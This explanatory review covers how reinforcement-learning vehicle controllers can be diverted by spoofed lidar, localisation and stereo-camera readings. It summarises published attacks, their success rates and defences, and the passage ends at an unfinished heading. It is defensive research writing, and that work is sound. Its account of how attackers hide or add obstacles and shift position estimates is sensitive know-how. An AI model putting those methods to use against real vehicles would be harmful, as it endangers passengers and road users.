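# Attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers of autonomous vehicles through false sensor readings

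## How a vehicle learns to drive by reinforcement and what its sensors tell it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use it to train controllers for cars, small robots and drones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists automobile racing and drone racing among the contests in which RL has beaten human world champions. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) names Waymo and Tesla as companies that use RL in their self-driving cars.

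An RL controller picks each action from the vehicle's sensor readings. Someone who feeds a sensor a false distance may therefore be able to send the vehicle off its route without tampering with its software. Researchers have published attacks on RL systems since 2017, but Demontis and colleagues found that most of the attacks on driving had been tried only in simulators.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

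RL treats driving as a loop of short steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes the positions of the vehicle and other cars and the colour of the traffic light. The sensors produce an observation $o_t$ of that state. The policy, a trained rule, maps the observation to an action $a_t$, such as braking or turning left. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. During training the vehicle also receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step, for example positive for getting closer to the destination and negative for a collision. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors pick up next.

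Much of the literature uses notation that does not distinguish the state from the observation. In practice they constantly differ, since sensors have a limited range and a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each step by the true state, the observation, the action and the next state. The next state depends on the true state and the action, but the action depends on the observation (and perhaps on a memory of earlier ones). A false reading therefore changes the vehicle's action but not the current true state.

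The reward for a single step is a poor guide to driving, because a turn can cost nothing now and lead into a dead end. RL therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step from now and as about 3.5 if it comes ten steps from now.

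From the return comes the quantity that most of the attacks work on, the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. A vehicle with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no map and no further planning, because at each step it can take the available action with the highest Q-value.

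### From a table to a neural network

Q-learning is a method for finding these values by experience. It comes from the doctoral thesis of Chris Watkins, and as Royal Holloway, University of London, describes it, it can in principle learn the best control without first building a model of how the world behaves. The simplest version keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. After each step it corrects one entry:

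$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The bracket is a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old entry. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference to add to the old entry. Suppose a left turn brings no reward itself but leads to a place where the best action is worth 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new estimate is 9. If the entry starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it rises to 4.5 after the first try, 6.75 after the second and 7.875 after the third, approaching 9. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the right values if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces $\alpha$ at a suitable rate.

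The table becomes too large when the vehicle's sensors give many readings. *Tabular Q Learning*, an Imperial College London course page, recommends a table only where states and actions are discrete and not too numerous. A small robot with three distance sensors, each reading rounded to one of ten levels, has 1,000 possible observations, so with three actions its table needs 3,000 entries. A lidar that measures in 360 directions with the same rounding has $10^{360}$ possible observations. No computer could store that table, and the vehicle would hardly ever get the same observation twice.

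Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the observation. Mnih and colleagues popularized this approach in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their deep Q-network combined Q-learning with a neural network that took raw screen images of 1980s video games as input. It learned from random samples of its own stored experience, and training adjusted all the network's weights to reduce the square of the gap in the formula above. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design was used for every game, although a network trained on one game could not play another well.

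Unlike a table, a network also gives values for observations that never occurred in training. This is why networks are used, but a false observation therefore gets a value too, whether or not that value makes sense. Neural networks can also react strongly to tiny changes in their input, a weakness that Wu and colleagues trace to the work of Goodfellow and colleagues on image classifiers.

Some deep RL controllers choose actions without comparing Q-values. Policy-based methods adjust the policy's parameters directly to increase the return, which suits continuous quantities such as a steering angle. Actor-critic methods train a policy and a value estimate together. Li and colleagues describe two actor-critic methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), as the dominant choices in recent work on driving.

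### How a vehicle measures distance

Lidar sends out laser light and usually measures distance by timing the reflection. The light travels to a surface and back, so the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. Measurements in many directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surrounding surfaces. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Viktor and Kiss, 2026) reports that lidar has centimetre accuracy by day and night. However, rain, fog and snow weaken the beam, and large raindrops can produce false reflections.

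Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and relative speed. It can measure speed because a moving object shifts the frequency of the waves it reflects. Long-range car radars reach about 250 metres and work well in bad weather, but they show less detail than lidar, and a wave that bounces off several surfaces can make an object appear where there is none.

Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound too high for people to hear. They are cheap but have a short range, which Viktor and Kiss put at one to five metres and *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* puts at two. Cars use them mostly for parking.

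All three sensors infer distance from a returning signal, and a signal from another source can pass for an echo. This happens even without an attacker. Lidars on two cars can interfere with each other, and neighbouring ultrasonic sensors need identification codes so that each can reject the others' echoes. Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor a false signal that it processes as real. Most self-driving cars combine several kinds of sensor, which makes a single false reading less dangerous, though how much less depends on the design. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, warns that such a car may still depend critically on one calibration chain or one central processor.

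### Where the policy sits in the vehicle

Most self-driving systems pass sensor data through a chain of modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Demontis and colleagues group these into three. Perception turns raw readings into objects and positions. Planning chooses the route, the manoeuvre and the path. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. This design makes it easier to find the source of a fault, but an error in an early module affects the later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

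An RL policy can sit at several points in this chain. It may do part of the planning by choosing among a few manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane, changing it or giving way, while a conventional controller carries them out. Or it may set the steering angle and acceleration directly. Some systems use two policies, one to choose the manoeuvre and one to control the wheel and pedals. In end-to-end driving, one learned model replaces the separate modules and turns sensor data into driving decisions. An early example is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a camera image and a laser range finder, though without RL.

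Where the policy sits in the driving system affects how an attacker can mislead it. If the policy is in the planning module, a false distance must first get through perception, which may discard it as noise or override it with another sensor's reading. An end-to-end policy has no separate perception stage. Demontis and colleagues point out that one perturbed observation then corrupts perception and planning together, and that an error in the sensor data may become visible only in the steering.

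### A junction with a false reading

In a made-up example, a vehicle is at a junction where its destination lies just past the left turn and the right turn leads there by a detour. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 10 for arriving, the left turn has value 9 and the right turn has value 5, roughly what the reward is worth six or seven steps away. In training, the vehicle also met this junction with the left road blocked. Turning left then meant backing out and starting again, so the left turn's value in that case was 1.

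| What the sensors report | Value of left | Value of right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left road open | 9 | 5 | Left |
| Left road blocked | 1 | 5 | Right |

Now suppose that the left road is open, but a range sensor reports an obstacle in it. The observation matches the second row, where 5 is more than 1, so the vehicle turns right. The attacker has not altered the policy. The vehicle acts as it was trained to, and turning right would have been better if the obstacle had been real. The true loss is 4, the difference between 9 and 5, but the vehicle's calculation does not include it because 5 is the best value available given the false observation.

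The vehicle takes the action with the highest value, so a false reading diverts it only by changing which action ranks first. If the reading lowered the value of the left turn only to 6, the vehicle would still turn left, because the right turn is worth 5. If the right turn were worth 0, the vehicle would turn left even if the false obstacle lowered that turn's value to 1 (or it would stop, if the policy has stopping among its actions). Whether a wrong distance diverts a vehicle therefore depends on how good its alternatives are, as well as on how wrong the distance is.

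Because the controller runs in a closed loop, its next observation after the right turn comes from a different road. If the sensors are accurate from then on, the policy picks the best route from there, and in this example the vehicle still reaches its destination, but later. An attacker would have to mislead it again at later steps to keep it away permanently. A hand-written route planner given the same false reading would also turn right, although RL controllers may be unusual targets for other reasons.

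### Kinds of attack

Demontis and colleagues, whose survey currently covers 86 studies, sort attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, knowledge and timing.

A test-time attack targets a finished policy, as in the junction example, while a training-time attack interferes with the policy's learning, for instance by falsifying its observations or rewards.

An attacker at test time usually has one of two goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the policy to do badly, which in RL means making the return as low as possible; the survey's examples are a car that veers off the road or hits the guardrail. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to bring the vehicle to a chosen place or behaviour, such as a particular dead end. Most published test-time attacks are untargeted. The false reading at the junction could serve either purpose, depending on whether the attacker wants the vehicle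 on the right-hand road or merely wants it to arrive late. Demontis and colleagues class both kinds of attack as violations of integrity, meaning that the system runs but takes actions it should not. They also list violations of privacy, such as copying a policy by watching it act, and found only one study of that.

Some training-time attacks spoil the whole policy, either by preventing it from learning its task or by making it learn the attacker's policy instead, as when a car meant for right-hand traffic learns to drive on the left. The survey classifies these as violations of availability, because the vehicle loses the ability it should have had. Other attacks leave the policy working in almost all situations. It may fail only in certain cases, such as by leaving a roundabout at the wrong exit, or it may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in training that appears only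 when a certain input occurs. The survey classifies these as violations of integrity, and they are hard to notice because the vehicle drives normally in ordinary tests.

A white-box attacker knows the policy's internals, including its learned weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. A gray-box attacker knows some of the internals, perhaps the rewards but not the learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues call full knowledge unrealistic in practice but value white-box experiments as a measure of the worst that could happen. Only a minority of the driving attacks they reviewed work under realistic black-box conditions, so high success rates in this literature often come from attackers with unusually good access.

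A perturbation is a change that the attacker makes to the observation, and its bound, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed. If $\varepsilon$ is half a metre, a true distance of 20 metres can read as anything from 19.5 to 20.5 metres. Researchers set small bounds partly because small changes are harder to detect. A spoofed obstacle in the middle of an open road changes the observation by far more than any such bound allows, so results for small perturbations and results for spoofed obstacles measure different things, even when both attacks falsify a range sensor's readings.

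## Two Q-learning vehicles, one diverted and one not

Two published experiments come fairly close to the junction example, because both used vehicles trained with Q-learning. One team fed a robot false sensor data, and it took wrong routes. Another team falsified a simulated racing car's readings of its own position, and the car drove on almost undisturbed. The car crashed often only when the team directly changed its steering decisions.

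### A robot on the wrong route

Clark, Doran and Glisson (2018), in *A Malicious Attack on the Machine Learning Policy of a Robotic System*, designed a robotic vehicle that used Q-learning to choose its route in real time, in surroundings that could change, and then attacked it. A survey by Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the attack in more detail. The robot had to reach a destination, and the attacker tried to lure it onto wrong routes by tampering with its sensor data. Clark and colleagues call their attack "indirect", presumably because it changes the policy's inputs but not the policy itself.

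It is not clear which sensor Clark and colleagues used. They name none in their abstract, and Ilahi and colleagues write only of "sensory data". The index terms of the paper by Clark and colleagues include radio-frequency identification, in which small tags answer a reader's radio signal. A robot can work out its location from tags along its path, so the false input may have been a location rather than a distance. This is only a hint, because index terms often include topics that a paper mentions only briefly. The case is therefore evidence about false sensor data in general, and it would be a mistake to cite it as an attack on a range sensor.

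The attacker needed the trained policy, so Ilahi and colleagues class the attack as white-box. The attacker did not need the hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate), because after training the Q-values alone determine which action follows which reading. Clark and colleagues had designed the robot themselves, so they already had its policy, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

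Once the false input stopped, the robot returned to the correct route without any repair. Ilahi and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change a vehicle's behaviour temporarily and leave little or no evidence. Clark and colleagues also say in their abstract that they have findings on "artifact issues"; in digital forensics, artifacts are the traces that an event leaves in a system. A trained Q-learner that has stopped learning should recover in this way and keep no trace of the attack. The false reading makes it look up the wrong row of its table, and the next true reading makes it look up the right one. No entry changes, so an investigator who examined the robot afterwards would find the same Q-values as before. A log of the readings would help only if the investigator could compare it with what had really been on the road, because otherwise it would show a vehicle driving sensibly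 around an obstacle.

Ilahi and colleagues report a similar recovery in a communications system that used deep RL. Its performance dropped while attackers added noise to a feedback channel and recovered when the noise ended. So the robot's recovery was probably not peculiar to its design. It does depend on the policy having no memory, though, because a policy that also uses earlier observations could keep acting on a false reading for some time after the attack ends. Recovery also doesn't undo a collision or make up the time lost on a detour.

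The abstract gives no success rate or number of runs, and Ilahi and colleagues add neither. In the follow-up, *Detection and defense of cyberattacks on the machine learning control of robotic systems* (2024), Clark, Andel and colleagues use a simulated vehicle. They consider a wider range of attacks on the learned controller, discuss how plausible direct and indirect attacks are, and turn towards defence by proposing ways to detect them. Because the vehicle is simulated, the study cannot confirm what happened to the robot.

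### Q-learning or deep reinforcement learning

The sources disagree about which learning algorithm the robot used. Clark and colleagues refer to "the Q learning algorithm", while Ilahi and colleagues describe a deep RL policy and list the victim as a deep Q-network.

Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, treat the deep Q-network as one form of Q-learning, so many Q-learners are not deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network learns from stored experience, and two further measures keep its training stable: a second copy of the network holds the training target fixed for a while, and the rewards are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Behzadan and Munir remark that practical Q-learning commonly approximates the values, often with a neural network, so an abstract that mentions only "Q-learning" may still describe a system that uses one.

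Still, "Q-learning" is the better description. The robot's designers use that term, and neither their abstract nor their index terms mention a neural network or deep learning. In the survey's favor, Ilahi and colleagues list a different attack, on a model of a water reservoir, under plain "Q-Learning", so they did not call everything deep. But their survey is about deep RL, which may have led them to label a borderline case as deep.

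If the robot used a table, its detour did not result from neural networks' sensitivity to tiny input changes, and the attack worked as in the junction example.

### A racing car that stayed on the track

*Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, by He and Mori (February 2024), reports a much better documented test. They used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and chose a Q-learning driver published by Karavolos in 2013 for its simplicity. The course had no extremely sharp curves. Each run lasted 30 seconds with a speed limit of 120 km/h, so no run covered more than a kilometre.

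He and Mori falsified two readings, the car's angle and its sideways position in the lane, neither of which comes from a range sensor. The error was 0.1 in some runs and 0.3 in others, always in the direction that made a collision more likely, and the attack was active only while the car was already off centre in a turn. They give no units, but they set the attack's conditions for the same two readings on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.3 was probably not subtle. The longer version of the study, *Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs* (He, Zhao and Mori, 2024), describes the errors as relatively large.

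He and Mori write in one place that the driver "remained unaffected" by the false readings and in another that the success rate was close to zero. They do not define success, but the stated aim was a collision. They also do not give the number of runs for this part of the test.

In the other half of the experiment, He and Mori left the readings alone and changed the driver's decision, moving the steering to the neighbouring setting. They repeated this 50 times. The attack succeeded in about 60% of runs under the stricter of two sets of conditions for switching it on, and in about 78% under the looser set, which the car met more often. They take this to mean that more frequent interference raises the success rate, which is plausible, but 50 runs are few. If each percentage rests on 50 runs, the true rates could lie between about 46% and 72% and between about 65% and 87%, and these ranges overlap.

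For the false readings, He and colleagues assume a malicious maintainer who knows the whole model and hides code in it during fine-tuning, so that the numbers change inside the software. This is a very different attacker from a stranger at the roadside with a spoofing device. For the changed decisions, they assume an attacker who knows only the type of model but can overwrite its output. They regard the false readings as the realistic threat and the changed decisions as a theoretical probe. The attacker with less knowledge succeeded where the other failed, because overwriting the output bypasses the policy altogether. A hand-written controller would also crash if someone kept changing its steering commands, so the 60% and 78% are weak evidence about RL, though they do help to explain why the false readings failed.

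### What five steering settings do to a small error

He and Mori attribute the failure to the driver's limited steering options. It could choose only 0.5, 0.1, 0, −0.1 or −0.5, so small errors in the readings rarely changed its choice.

As at the junction, an error $\delta$ in the observation $o$ matters only if it changes which action ranks first:

$$\arg\max_a Q(o+\delta,\,a) \;\neq\; \arg\max_a Q(o,\,a)$$

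If the best action leads the next best by a margin $m$ and the error shifts each value by at most $\kappa$, the choice cannot change as long as $m > 2\kappa$. At worst, the best action loses $\kappa$ and the next best gains $\kappa$. In the junction example, the left turn was worth 9 and the right turn 5, a margin of 4. An error that shifts each value by at most 1.5 leaves the left turn ahead, by 7.5 to 6.5 at worst.

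With steering, the margin is a distance on the road. To use invented thresholds, a driver might steer back gently (setting 0.1) when the car is between 0.2 and 0.6 off centre, and hard (setting 0.5) beyond that. If the car is 0.4 off centre and the reading is wrong by 0.1, the driver receives 0.3 or 0.5 and steers gently either way. A driver with continuous steering, turning the wheel in proportion to the offset, would steer a quarter too much or too little.

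Coarse steering is not safer at every moment, however. If the car is 0.55 off centre and the reading is 0.65, the coarse driver's steering jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, five times as much, while the proportional driver steers only about a sixth more. Coarseness makes most small errors harmless and a few much worse. The positions of the thresholds therefore matter as much as the number of settings. The settings in He and Mori's driver are unevenly spaced, with steps of 0.1 near the middle and 0.4 at the edges.

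The changed-decision runs give some support to He and Mori's explanation. In those runs, steering one setting away from the right one usually caused a crash under the same conditions. If the false readings had regularly pushed the driver one setting the wrong way, many of the runs with false readings should have ended in crashes too. Almost none did, so the false readings probably changed the driver's choice rarely, or too briefly to matter.

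It is less certain that the five steering settings were the cause. A Q-table also rounds the readings, so an error too small to move a reading into another row has no effect. If Karavolos's driver uses such a table, this may have protected it as much as the rounding of its steering did. The car also had many chances to correct itself. A driver that receives a position wrong by a fixed amount tends to settle a little to one side of the lane, and a car can drive like that for a long time without hitting anything. Repeating the test on the same driver with finer steering could separate these explanations. He and Mori leave continuous steering, which many deep RL driving policies use, to future research.

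He and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not necessarily optimised the false readings against an RL driver. They used errors of fixed size in a direction that seemed harmful. They assumed an attacker who knew the whole model, but their attack made little use of that knowledge. The result is encouraging for crude errors but does not show how the driver would perform against the worst error of the same size.

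### Why the results do not contradict each other

| | Clark and colleagues | He and Mori |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Robot finding its way to a destination | Simulated racing car |
| False readings | Sensor data of an unnamed kind | Angle and sideways position |
| Size of the error | Not stated in the abstract | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| What the policy chose | A route | One of five steering settings |
| Sign of success | A wrong route | A collision |
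| Outcome | Wrong routes until the false input stopped | Almost no collisions |

The two experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect whether a Q-learning vehicle is vulnerable, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The most important difference may be what counted as a successful attack. An attacker can send a robot the wrong way by changing one decision, because the robot then has a stretch of road to cover before the next one. Making a car crash by steering usually takes many wrong decisions in a row, because the car can correct one bad turn of the wheel a moment later. By He and Mori's standard, the robot's detours would count as failed attacks, since nothing suggests that it hit anything.

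A lenient definition of success can make an attack look almost perfect. Ilahi and colleagues describe an attack in which Chen and colleagues added confusing obstacles to a clean map used by a deep RL pathfinder. Chen and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the robot failed to reach its destination or merely arrived late, and it succeeded at least 99.91% of the time. Late arrival is an easy standard to meet, and the false obstacle in the junction example would have met it, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to delay a delivery.

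Routing decisions are coarse, because a vehicle at a junction must take one road or another. A slightly wrong reading will usually leave the route unchanged, as it left the racing car's steering unchanged, but a reading wrong enough to change the decision sends the vehicle down a different road. The coarseness that probably helped He and Mori's driver would therefore not have protected Clark and colleagues' robot from a very wrong reading. Neither the abstract nor the survey gives the size of the error, which is the one thing needed to compare the two cases directly.

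Neither case is good evidence about whether an outsider with a transmitter could get a false signal through a full-size vehicle's sensors. He and Mori changed numbers in a simulation, and Clark and colleagues attacked a robot of their own design. Ilahi and colleagues point out that someone attacking a self-driving car may have no direct access to its sensors and may be able to act only on its surroundings.

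If the published account is right, this one robot is enough to show that false data alone can divert a Q-learning vehicle, with no change to its policy, and that the vehicle can then resume its route normally. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, or whether it would work on a robot that the attackers had not designed.

Showing that something does not happen takes far more evidence, and He and Mori rightly call their experiments preliminary. Even if they also ran the false readings 50 times and got no crash, the true crash rate could still be almost 6% per run. Each run was at most a kilometre long, so that could mean a crash about every 17 kilometres.

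## False distance readings on real vehicles

The two Q-learning experiments did not show whether an outsider can make a real vehicle's sensors report a wrong distance. Security researchers have done this, first with sensors in a laboratory and by 2025 with a car travelling at 60 km/h.

These tests attacked conventional driving software (usually with a neural network to detect objects), programs that estimate a vehicle's position, and stereo cameras. None of the tests targeted an RL controller, so they show what kinds of false input could reach an RL policy but not how the policy would respond.

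### How an outside signal changes a measured distance

A basic lidar can mistake another laser's light for the reflection of its own pulse, and the timing of that light then determines the distance the lidar measures. The surface seems nearer if the false light arrives before the real reflection would, and farther away if it arrives after.

An attacker can use this to add points where there is nothing, to move the points of a real object, or to hide the object by drowning out its reflections (jamming). Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that moving an object's points beyond the sensor's range also hides it, because the software no longer treats it as an obstacle. Little can be recovered from the points that remain after jamming, which *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform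 Representation* (2026) describes as almost random noise. The defence it proposes therefore uses the raw light signal from which the lidar computes its points.

Modas and colleagues review tests in which attackers hid objects from radar and ultrasonic sensors and added false ones while cars were parking or reversing. In these tests, the methods worked only against slow vehicles.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks, assumes a roadside attacker who knows how the lidar scans but has no access to the driving software's models. Researchers who study lidar attacks therefore often use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what the attacker knows about the sensor, while in RL research the terms describe what the attacker knows about the policy. A laser changes only part of the scan, unlike most simulated attacks on RL policies, which change every reading slightly.

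### A car that was not there

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detect an obstacle that did not exist. They first added false lidar points in the shape of a wall and other objects at various angles, but Apollo's neural network never detected an obstacle, probably because their laser could falsify only a narrow slice of the lidar's view. They succeeded with a few dozen points chosen specifically to mislead the network, although a real car can return as many as a thousand.

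This attack succeeded about 75% of the time with the largest number of false points that the laser could reliably produce, and 43% of the time on average across all the numbers tried. Success meant that Apollo detected an obstacle two to eight metres ahead. Cao and colleagues tested the attack on 300 scans from 30 seconds of driving that Baidu had recorded on local roads in California. They used a real laser and a real lidar to find out which false points they could produce, but they added those points to the recording by computer. Their laboratory lidar also had a lower resolution than the one that made the recording. The attack needed white-box access to Apollo's network, which they considered a reasonable assumption because an attacker could reverse-engineer the software.

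To test how the false obstacle would affect driving, the researchers fed scans from successful attacks into Apollo's simulator. A car moving at 43 km/h stopped within a second, and a car waiting at a red light did not move when the light turned green. The simulator did not model physics, so the car did exactly what the software planned. Stopping that fast takes about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary tyres usually manage, so a real car would have needed longer. As at the junction, the outcome depended on what else the car could do. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default only from at least 15 metres away, and the false obstacle was closer than that.

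Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly demonstrate the attack in the real world, where the attacker would have to keep a laser aimed precisely at the lidar of a passing car.

### Lidar spoofing at road speed

Aiming remained an obstacle for years. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) lists eight earlier physical tests. Most used a stationary lidar, none had a target moving faster than 5 km/h, and none worked from more than 15 metres away.

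Sato and colleagues attacked a car travelling at 60 km/h, starting from 110 metres away. They kept an object hidden from the car's detector with a success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the braking distance from 60 km/h, so a car that first detects the object there has no time to react. They assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

In a separate, closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues attacked a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, another open-source driving system. When they hid a car-sized mock-up of a parked car, the vehicle did not detect it and crashed into it. They ran the test at night on a private road, at only 5 km/h to avoid damaging the site. The 96% measures what a detector missed, not how a self-driving car behaved.

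Newer lidars are harder to deceive. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some mark their pulses so that the receiver can reject those of other lidars. Manufacturers introduced marking to prevent interference between lidars, but it also helps against attackers. According to Sato and colleagues, random timing defeats every attack that must be synchronized with the lidar's scan, including the usual way of adding objects. Hiding objects is harder to prevent, and they did it even against lidars with marked pulses, given some knowledge of the scan. On newer lidars, an attacker would therefore find it harder to add a false obstacle to the left road in the junction example than to hide a real one.

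### A vehicle wrong about its own position

Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. In a technique called scan matching, a program compares the latest point cloud with an earlier one, or with a stored map, and looks for the position where the two fit best. False points can shift the best fit to the wrong position.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested this outdoors with a small ground vehicle that passed a roadside laser. The paper assumed a vehicle that relies on lidar alone and follows a fixed route known to the attacker, as an autonomous bus might. The table gives the error in estimated position for three widely used localisation methods.

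| Localisation method | Points hidden | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The study's main claim of an error above 4.2 metres with all three methods holds only for hiding. But every error in the table exceeds both the 0.29 metres that would put a car on the lane line on a local road and the 0.74 metres that would do so on a highway.

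These are errors in the estimated position, not distances by which the vehicle left its lane. But if a self-driving vehicle's estimate is four metres too far to the left, a controller that follows the planned route steers four metres to the right, and the vehicle leaves the road while its software shows it on course. He and Mori also falsified a vehicle's position, but they had to assume a malicious maintainer inside the software. The results of Nagata and colleagues suggest that an outsider could also cause this kind of error, provided the vehicle's position comes from lidar alone.

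In simulations of the hiding attack, a laser placed at random caused an average error of about 1.1 metres, while one in a carefully chosen spot caused 14.1 metres. Scan matching usually works when part of the view is hidden, because surfaces in other directions still fix the vehicle's position. It fails most easily in open places where nearly all the useful surfaces are on one side.

In the simulations, adding points did more harm than hiding them, but on the real vehicle hiding worked better with all three methods. Nagata and colleagues think this was because their equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

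### Checking lidar against inertial sensors

Nagata and colleagues suggested in 2025 that inertial sensors might make localisation more resilient. These sensors measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation from within, so a laser cannot falsify their readings by changing the point cloud. A year later, they showed that including inertial data in the position estimate is not enough.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed an attack for streets and buildings, where many surfaces normally keep scan matching accurate. The attack uses false points that change over time instead of a fixed false wall. They simulated it on recorded drives with three localisation programs, two of which combine lidar with inertial data. An attack counted as successful if the estimated position was wrong by at least three metres. The new attack succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, against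 22.8% for the fixed wall.

In a physical test indoors, with the sensors mounted much as they would be on a mobile robot, the attack's success rate was close to 100% against all three programs. That rate comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded sensor data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. The attacker had to know the vehicle's route and how its lidar scans, and Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against newer lidars.

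Their defence keeps the two sources of information apart and compares them. One estimate of the vehicle's movement comes from lidar, the other from inertial sensors (or from counting wheel turns). The program combines two differences into one number:

$$D = w_{\text{ori}}\,E_{\text{orientation}} + w_{\text{speed}}\,E_{\text{speed}}$$

$E_{\text{orientation}}$ and $E_{\text{speed}}$ measure how much the two estimates disagree about direction and speed, and the weights $w$ set how much each term counts. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program discards the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning, which means adding the measured movement to the last trusted position. After the attack, it restarts the lidar localisation and joins the new path to the old one. This defence needs only sensors that vehicles commonly have, whereas an earlier one by the same group needed the lidar's raw signal,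 which most commercial lidars do not make available.

In simulation, 96% of the check's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught 97% of what it should have caught (its recall). Nagata and colleagues had set the weights and the threshold on different courses from those used for the test, which makes the figures more credible. But precision depends on how common attacks are. If half of the tested moments were under attack, the two figures imply a false alarm in about 4% of the undisturbed moments. At those rates, if real traffic had one attacked moment in a thousand, only about 2% of the alarms would be genuine.

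A short false alarm does little harm, because the vehicle relies on dead reckoning only briefly. Frequent false alarms would reduce accuracy, since small errors in dead reckoning add up. Nagata and colleagues also had difficulty choosing good weights for a course not known in advance, so the defence currently suits a shuttle on a fixed route better than a taxi.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

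A stereo camera measures distance without sending anything out. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software finds the same detail in both. The nearer the detail, the more it shifts between the pictures:

$$Z = \frac{f\,B}{d}$$

A stereo camera calculates distance as $Z = fB/d$, where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the two lenses, and $d$ the shift in pixels between the two images. If $fB$ is 100, a shift of 5 pixels means 20 metres. If the software matches the wrong details and finds a shift of 3 pixels, the distance becomes 33 metres, and with 7 pixels it becomes 14 metres. Underestimating the shift by 2 pixels therefore adds 13 metres, while overestimating it by 2 pixels removes 6.

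*DoubleStar* (2021) had already exploited such mismatches with strong lights. The software matched two separate glares as if they were one object and reported an obstacle close by. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), most other work on stereo cameras consisted of digital attacks with white-box access.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns, designed without machine learning, can make stereo cameras misjudge distance because each stripe looks like the next. They tested the patterns on two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that fuses stereo images with lidar, and two commercial cameras. The largest shifts on one of the cameras made an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

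The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested the effect on driving. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. Half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The university has a closed facility for such tests, so the result does not come from public traffic. In a driving simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers about 5.6 metres in half a second.

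The braking resulted from an obstacle that seemed closer than it was. An obstacle that seems 20 metres farther away than it is could be more dangerous, since a car might brake too late, but the abstract reports no such crash. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that the fault can also occur naturally, for example when a camera faces a striped fence. A vehicle that brakes for no visible reason may therefore not be under attack.

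Existing defences did not work against the patterns, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues built their own. For the conventional algorithms, they added a check that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from settling on the wrong match. For the neural networks, they changed the models instead of relying on more training examples.

### From the sensor to the wheels

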